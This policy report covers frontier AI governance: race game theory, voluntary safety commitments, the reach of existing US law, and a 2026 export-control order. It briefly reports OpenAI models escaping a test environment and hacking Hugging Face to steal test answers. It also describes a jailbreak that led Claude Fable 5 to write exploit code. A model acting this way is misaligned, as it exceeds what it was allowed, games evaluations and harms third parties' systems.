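# Changing the rules of frontier AI development: the laws, standards and institutions needed, and where existing ones fall short

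## Why developers race, and what a rule would have to change

Frontier AI governance is the effort to set and enforce rules for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These systems are general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, Gemini and the GPT models behind ChatGPT. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a marketing campaign, and other companies can build it into their own products, so its uses aren't fixed when it is made. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Few companies do this, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each law defines the group differently.

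Rules depend on governance infrastructure, meaning the bodies, powers, standards, information channels and testing capacity needed to write them, gather the facts, test the models and punish companies that break the rules. Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law needs new means of producing rules as well as new rules. Ordinary regulation sets requirements for companies and penalises those that fail to meet them, but hardly any legislature knows enough about frontier models to write those requirements. The US executive order of October 2023, since repealed, made developers of the largest models report the results of their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model) but did not specify which tests they should run.

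One of Hadfield's remedies is a national registry. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models are, what data went into them, which tests they have run and what they know of the risks. They would not have to meet a safety standard. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so a regulator could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Another remedy is a regulatory market, in which the government sets an outcome, such as no added risk of a bioweapon, and licenses competing private firms to work out the technical requirements and hold developers to them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes this because public bodies cannot turn law into technical requirements fast enough, and the industry bodies that might do so have no democratic mandate to settle questions of value. Hadfield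 concedes that the scheme depends entirely on the government's ability to police the licensed firms. The government would still need considerable expertise, though less than it needs to regulate developers directly.

All this machinery is worth having only if it changes what developers find it worthwhile to do.

### Two reasons to go faster than is safe

Developers do not bear all the harm they may cause. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. For nearly every risk, the panel rated the vulnerability of users and the affected public at 4 to 5 on a five-point scale, and typically rated that of developers at 3 to 4. It assigned the highest responsibility for reducing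 the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. Whoever controls a risk has too little reason to reduce it when others carry the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Liability law is one way to shift the loss back to developers.

Each developer also fears losing ground if it slows alone. The same experts ranked competition between developers, or between states, among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) if companies and governments carry on as they are, and about 7% if they take cost-effective precautions. These figures are opinions, and each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be. Still, the estimate falls by as much as the one for dangerous capabilities, which started higher, so the panel seems to think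 policy can affect the race.

The two problems need different solutions. A monopolist would still spend too little on protecting other people, and companies that paid for every harm they caused might still race. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms sometimes keep racing towards human-level AI even after its expected value has turned negative. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning but would still suffer a large enough catastrophe, whoever caused it.

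### The race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide, once and at the same time, whether to slow down or race. The table gives A's payoff in invented units that stand for everything A cares about; B's payoffs mirror A's.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 2 on racing | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3 | 3 | 4 |
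| Race | Slow | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Slow | Race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if company B slows, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is A's better choice whatever B does (it is the dominant strategy), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both slowed. Better information does not help, because a company that is certain its rival will slow still prefers to race.

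A penalty of 2 on racing reverses this. If B slows, A now gets 3 from slowing and 2 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from slowing and −1 from racing. Without the penalty, racing gained A at most 1, so any certain penalty above 1 would be enough. But regulators don't catch every violation. If they catch a racing company with probability *d*, the expected penalty is 2*d*, which deters racing only when *d* is above one half.

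The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Here slowing together is worth 4 and racing alone only 3, perhaps because the winner may lose control of what it has built. A's better choice therefore depends on what B does. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is then worth 4*q* to A, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Slowing is better when 4*q* > 1 + 2*q*, or when *q* is above one half. A thus has reason to slow, even without a threat of punishment, if it has good enough reason to believe that B is slowing too. Verification can provide grounds for that belief, so in a stag hunt it can serve the purpose that penalties served in the prisoner's dilemma.

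Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much they fear catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, scores a joint pause as 0, victory as *W* and catastrophe as −*D*. If *p* is the probability that the winner's system brings catastrophe, building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This is worse than a joint pause when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*), and the race is then a stag hunt. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good, *p* has to exceed 50%; if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. One commenter objected that a leader who expects victory to bring an enormously longer life may set *W* very high, which would raise the threshold.

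In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two countries. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although both may still accelerate.

Developers may all prefer racing to all being safe, which game theorists call a deadlock. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so without any risk of disaster both would rather race. Playing safe together earns more overall only once the maximum risk that unsafe play can build up passes about 13%. Companies in a deadlock would resist a common rule, and the argument for one would have to rest on harm to outsiders.

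Rivals may also disagree about which game they are in. If A thinks it is a stag hunt and B thinks it is a prisoner's dilemma, B will race whatever A does, and A will race too because it expects B to. An agreement that relies on verification alone can therefore fail if even one rival sees a prisoner's dilemma. A guaranteed penalty of 2 for racing makes slowing the better choice in both games, so penalties are more reliable than verification alone, but nobody can penalise racing without first detecting it.

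The speed of detection matters as much as detection itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how large a head start cheating provides, and that verification helps by making a large lead harder to build. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise treats cheating as a secret advance that brings a later advantage, and monitoring as a way to limit it. Openness can do harm near the end of a race, however. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a competitor that is behind may rush to deploy an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is about to win. The paper proposes sharing the prize so that coming second is no longer ruinous.

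### What the table leaves out

Real AI races involve more than two developers. In the Chicago model, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter. Restricting those resources does not always help, because when there are only a few firms, extra resources may let them do more safety work as well. Developers also start from different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes a frontrunner, which may pause from a position of strength, from a laggard, which has reason to cut corners to catch up.

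A government that could penalise its own developers may also want them to win, and its penalties may not reach developers abroad. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its capabilities can spread to people not bound by any agreement between A and B, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many companies want open-weight models to be available. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July 2026 in which 235 companies, including NVIDIA and Amazon, argued that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

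Delay also means losing some of AI's benefits. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that put AI's economic rewards at $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. The table counts only what the companies themselves care about, so it leaves out both the patient who waits an extra year for a treatment and the victim of an accident. A rule that moved both companies from racing to slowing could therefore be worth much more to society than the table implies, or much less.

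### What the developers' own staff asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They also warned that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

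*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a first-day list of 1,134 signatories to the open letter, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison puts the total at 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi, reproduces endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as companies. It also gives a rough count of signatories as a share of staff, at about 10% for Anthropic, 3% for OpenAI and 2% for Google DeepMind. Google told Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

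The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. They proposed no speed limit or trigger for one, and did not say who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to pause later, not a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This restraint probably widened support, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the wording as far too soft about the chance that AI destroys civilisation.

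In the table's terms, the statement suggests that its signatories foresee a time when they would rather slow together than race together, and so do not think they are in a deadlock. It cannot show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because slowing alone is the worst outcome in both. It is also weak evidence of what they prefer, because signing is easy. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may favour common rules, whatever they think about the public good, because such rules relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

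### Whether institutions fit the problem

A government that took up the request would have to decide whether its existing agencies suit the job. *National Governance*, part of an online text on AI safety, defines institutional fit as how well institutions match the problems they handle. For frontier AI, institutions have to match the problem in scope, speed, expertise and reach.

Scope is the range of harms an agency covers. Self-driving cars mainly endanger people on the road, and traffic safety agencies already protect them. A general-purpose model can contribute to a cyberattack, a biased hiring decision and a teenager's self-harm, and different authorities handle these harms. Speed is whether rules can change as fast as the models do. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, modeled on product safety law, and its obligations depended on how a system was used. After ChatGPT appeared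 in November 2022, legislators had to revise the bill late in the process to cover models without a fixed use.

On expertise, Hadfield and Freedman observe in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that the people who understand AI best are overwhelmingly those who build and sell it. A regulator can test a car by buying one and crashing it, but an outsider who tests a proprietary model through its public interface has difficulty telling whether the company has since altered it. Reach is whether an agency's powers cover the conduct that causes the danger. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an agency whose powers begin at the point of sale would have had no power over it.

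Older institutions do not fail on every count. A medical regulator can still judge a diagnostic device that has a general-purpose model inside it, and governments have long regulated electricity, another general-purpose technology, at the source. An agency may have the scope and lack the speed, or have the expertise without the reach. The tools for changing the companies' payoffs, or for closing such gaps, are:

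- voluntary commitments by developers, and the laws already in force;
- thresholds that determine which developers and models a rule covers;
- technical standards;
- disclosure and incident reports;
- checks by independent evaluators;
- public power to stop a release;
- liability for harm;
- enforcers with adequate powers, penalties and staff;
- a division of authority between states, nations and international bodies;
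- pacing agreements among developers, which antitrust law may obstruct.

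## Judging what voluntary commitments have achieved

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires. In the race between companies A and B, such a promise changes A's payoffs only if A would lose something by breaking it. That requires a promise specific enough for people to tell whether A kept it, outsiders who can see what A did, and customers, staff or a regulator who will respond to a breach. Even a promise that A keeps may have changed nothing, since A may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

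### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the promises. The companies agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (a model's parameters), reward outsiders for finding flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and report what their models can and cannot do. They also agreed to study risks to society and build AI for problems such as cancer.

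Some of the commitments are easy to check, such as limiting access to the weights to staff who need it, but others, such as "protecting children", are not. In the July version, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that the text did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

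In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, partly because the commitments were vague.

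Companies did best on labelling audio and images, at 92.2%, but half of them make no models of that kind and mostly got the points automatically. They did worst on guarding model weights. The paper gives their average score there as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because it counts the software company Palantir as scoring zero in the first figure and full marks in the second.

A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero on that commitment, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. In other places the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also doesn't show what the promises changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but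 they had commercial reasons to do so anyway. So 53.3% is best read as the share of the promises that outsiders could confirm.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it assesses and limits severe risks, before the next summit in France in early 2025. The framework had to state thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the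 model's risks below those thresholds.

That gave outsiders a document, a deadline and a stopping rule to check. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company publicly explains why.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the eventual 20 signatories that had published no framework by the deadline. The count depends on what qualifies as a framework. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, notes that IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents. Mistral and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Seoul text provides no penalty for failing to publish one.

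Existing frameworks commit companies to less than they seem to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Ten companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead, but all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

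These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. Low scores were to be expected, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But the researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Most companies could therefore promise much more without devising new commitments.

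The Future of Life Institute published the most recent ratings in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may explain some of its low marks, but Mistral had promised to publish a framework.

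### Promises that depend on rivals

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. In an earlier version of its framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its pause commitments.

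Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company does this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

Competitor clauses have a reasonable defence. In the table of payoffs, a developer that slows while its rival races gets 0, the worst result, and a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. A promise to match the rival can also make restraint more likely. Suppose A is certain to do whatever B does. In the prisoner's dilemma, B can then no longer get 4 by racing alone. B gets 3 if it slows and 1 if it races, so it slows.

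But this works only if B believes that A will slow down when B does, and B has reason to doubt that because A would still earn more by racing. The clauses in the frameworks release A from its promises if B races, but they don't require A to slow down if B does. With more than two companies, the least careful one can also release all the others from their promises. The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do, but it allows approaches to change, so a company that rewrites its framework and explains why can still say it is following the text.

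### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who run xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. The Accord calls for four layers of control:

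1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
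4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Outsiders can find out fairly easily whether a company has a board committee and an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell what the auditor's approval means. Business Standard reports that the Accord neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, and the company decides what they are meant to do. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could narrow the differences between audits. Microsoft executives and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times, although both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

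The six signatories start from different places:

| Signatory | 2023 promises confirmed (Wang and colleagues) | Risk governance in framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 49% | B− |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 35% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 12% | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 15% | C− |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 23% | not rated |
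| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D |

Google's scores depend heavily on the question being asked. It could document most of what it promised in 2023, but its framework gave little detail on who makes decisions and who checks them. The Accord adds least at OpenAI, which already had a board committee able to reverse management's decisions, and at Anthropic, which had already promised roughly yearly outside reviews, though only of whether it followed its own procedures. It would add most at xAI, whose framework names no audit or oversight body, and at Google DeepMind, which has no audit mechanism, so the Accord is failing if neither of those two companies appoints an auditor.

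The administration argues that the companies can be trusted to supervise themselves. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. He called the Accord "morally binding". He has rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". According to the Accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

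Self-policing is most plausible where failures hurt the developer itself. When a model breaks into other companies' systems, it embarrasses the developer and worries the developer's customers. Even so, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them, but only if it was willing to overrule the executives.

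### The case for voluntary measures

Companies can make voluntary commitments faster than governments can pass laws. The first White House commitments came eight months after ChatGPT appeared, while European legislators were still rewriting their bill. The companies also know the technology best. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and apply the same practice in countries with different laws.

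Voluntary practice has also shaped legislation. When companies signed the Seoul commitments, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Since then, the code of practice under the EU AI Act has required its signatories to give safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish theirs. Legislators could be fairly confident that companies were able to produce such documents because several had already done so.

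Promises risk taking the place of rules. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The White House described the 2023 commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Three years later, the US government responded to a run of serious incidents with another set of promises.

### When a broken promise is against the law

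A company can break the law by misleading people about a voluntary promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. If a developer tells business customers that an outside auditor examines every model before release, and then releases one that no auditor has seen, the FTC could bring a case even though no law required the audit.

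Many safety promises would be hard to enforce this way. A company that says it "may consider" a pause has not lied if it doesn't pause. One that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it has probably misled nobody. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a claim about data security than for a pledge about how a company trains its models.

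The usual remedy is also weak. A first case normally ends without a fine, in an order to stop the deception, often with reporting duties for 20 years. The agency can seek fines if the company then violates the order. Facebook paid nothing when it settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2011, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to win refunds in court. The slower process that remains could return money to a developer's customers. But a hospital whose computers were disabled by an AI-assisted attack may never have been a customer, and private parties cannot sue under the Act.

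SB 53 goes further by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines also give developers a reason to promise less. The EU's code of practice limits how far they can do so by specifying criteria that a framework must meet.

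## Finding out how far existing law already reaches

Many laws, including the ban on deceptive practices, apply to AI developers even though legislators wrote them with other businesses in mind. A government considering a new law should first check what the existing ones can do. For each law, it needs to know which body has authority, what conduct that authority covers, when the body can first act, and what remedies are available. A law can be adequate on three of these points and still be useless against a particular danger because of the fourth.

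Here is the check for five kinds of US law:

| Kind of law | Who has authority | Conduct covered | When authority begins | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulation (medical devices) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Making and selling devices intended for medical use | Before sale, and often before tests on patients | Refusing permission, recalls |
| Consumer protection | FTC | Deceptive or unfair business practices | When a practice harms consumers or is likely to | Orders, with fines mostly for repeat violations |
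| Product safety | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Selling dangerous consumer products | When the product enters commerce | Recalls, bans, fines |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Sending controlled items abroad or releasing them to foreign nationals | Before the transfer | Licence requirements, criminal and civil penalties |
| Procurement | Each agency that buys | Supplying the government | When the government seeks a supplier | Contract terms, cancellation, exclusion |

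Some of these laws work well on AI. The FTC needed no AI statute to take action against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. The agency can also act against unfair practices, even when nobody has lied. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A lender that refuses someone credit has to give the reasons, whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

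The reach of product safety law is less certain. It covers "articles" sold to consumers, which clearly include a talking toy with a language model inside, but it is unsettled whether they include a model that people use over the internet.

### Four places where the law and the models don't fit

Laws that depend on a product's intended use cover general-purpose AI models poorly. In the US, for example, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and regulators infer that intention from evidence such as labels and advertising. The FDA therefore regulates a start-up that sells a skin-cancer detector built on a general-purpose model. It usually does not regulate the company that trained the model, as long as that company markets it as a general assistant, even if far more people show pictures of their moles to the assistant than to the detector.

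Another problem with dividing authority by sector is that sector regulators don't supervise AI developers. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. Health, banking and energy regulators can tell hospitals, banks and power grid operators to fix flaws faster, but only the developer can make the model refuse an attacker's request.

Product safety duties usually begin at sale, but a developer can train a model and use thousands of copies for its own research without selling anything. Criminal law still covers break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face, but the main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear whose intention counts when a model does something its developer didn't want. Legislators can impose duties before sale, as they do when they require a drug company to get permission before it tests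 a new drug on people, or a power company to get a permit before it builds a reactor.

Finally, many remedies come after the harm. In December 2023, the FTC reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for five years. Tort law, which makes those who wrongfully injure others pay, also acts after the harm. A late remedy can still deter a company that expects to be around to pay it. It does much less when the damage would exceed everything the company owns, or when thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model.

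### The case for relying on general law

People who prefer to rely on existing law think these gaps matter less than they seem. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a model writes a fraudulent letter, and an employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whatever software it uses. In April 2023, officials from four US agencies, including the FTC, jointly stated that their existing powers covered automated systems.

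The stronger part of the argument concerns what rules should target. A model that can find software flaws can help a hospital repair its computers or help a criminal attack them. A rule on the model would restrict the hospital as well as the criminal, which a rule against hacking would not do. Hospitals and banks, and the agencies that have supervised them for decades, also know more than a model's developer about what can go wrong in their work. On this view, governments should regulate how AI is used rather than the technology itself, because a statute about today's models may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

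This is convincing for hiring, lending and consumer fraud, where the user is a business that a regulator can find and fine. It is much less convincing where the user is a criminal in another country, who is already breaking the law and doesn't expect to be caught. Regulating uses also doesn't help when the developer is the only user. It can also be wasteful, because if a thousand companies build on a model with the same flaw, each has to discover it, when the developer could have fixed it once.

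Britain has tried something close to this approach. Since 2023 its government has asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields using their existing powers. A parliamentary inquiry found the resulting framework patchy. Britain has regulators for medical devices, financial services and personal data, but none responsible for hiring as a whole. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation but has no statutory power to demand access or stop a release. Parliament could fill the gap in hiring by giving particular regulators more power, as a defender of general law might propose, but there is no existing regulator whose powers it could extend to cover the training of frontier models.

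The United States has no such regulator either. Its government used an export law in June 2026 when it decided that a frontier model was too dangerous to leave online.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests) restricting access to the model's hacking abilities. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

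Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

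The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. The only sure way to exclude foreigners was to switch off both models for all customers, including Americans, which the company did that evening.

The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports both accounts. A person close to Anthropic said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. A senior White House official described the order as a last resort after officials had spent hours begging the company to work with them. Both accounts may be partly true. Fortune (2026) describes an ultimatum, then a flurry of calls, and then the formal letter, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) times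 at 5:21 pm in Washington. If the 90-minute figure is right, the period probably began with the ultimatum.

The official reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. Others complained that the company had not taken their request to fix the problem seriously enough, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

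Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak was narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour and not the model's hacking abilities in general. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. No developer knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the company argued that a rule allowing a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process based on technical facts.

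Anthropic had an obvious stake in these test results, but within two days more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting its position, and the government published no evidence against it. The best argument for the order rests on the underlying model's abilities rather than on this particular jailbreak. Anthropic itself described the model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, so officials could reasonably treat a small flaw in them as a warning of larger ones. That would justify an urgent investigation, but it is harder to see why it justified a shutdown when, by Anthropic's account, thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak.

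### Nineteen days and a private bargain

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. By the company's own argument, the classifier did little for public safety, since attackers could get the same help from other models.

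Another letter to the company, seen by Reuters, set out the terms. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately announced that it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models, along with computing power for their research. Other developers could learn roughly what Anthropic had promised, but not how much of it they would have to promise too.

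### Why export controls were a poor tool

The great advantage of export controls is speed, and a government facing a real emergency would want some power this fast. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence by sending an "is-informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do, and that nobody had conducted an interagency review of this letter.

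The legal basis was shaky, however. People mostly use a frontier model by sending requests to the developer's computers, where the model stays. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same bureau had said that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power. The order also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, but covered every foreign person worldwide.

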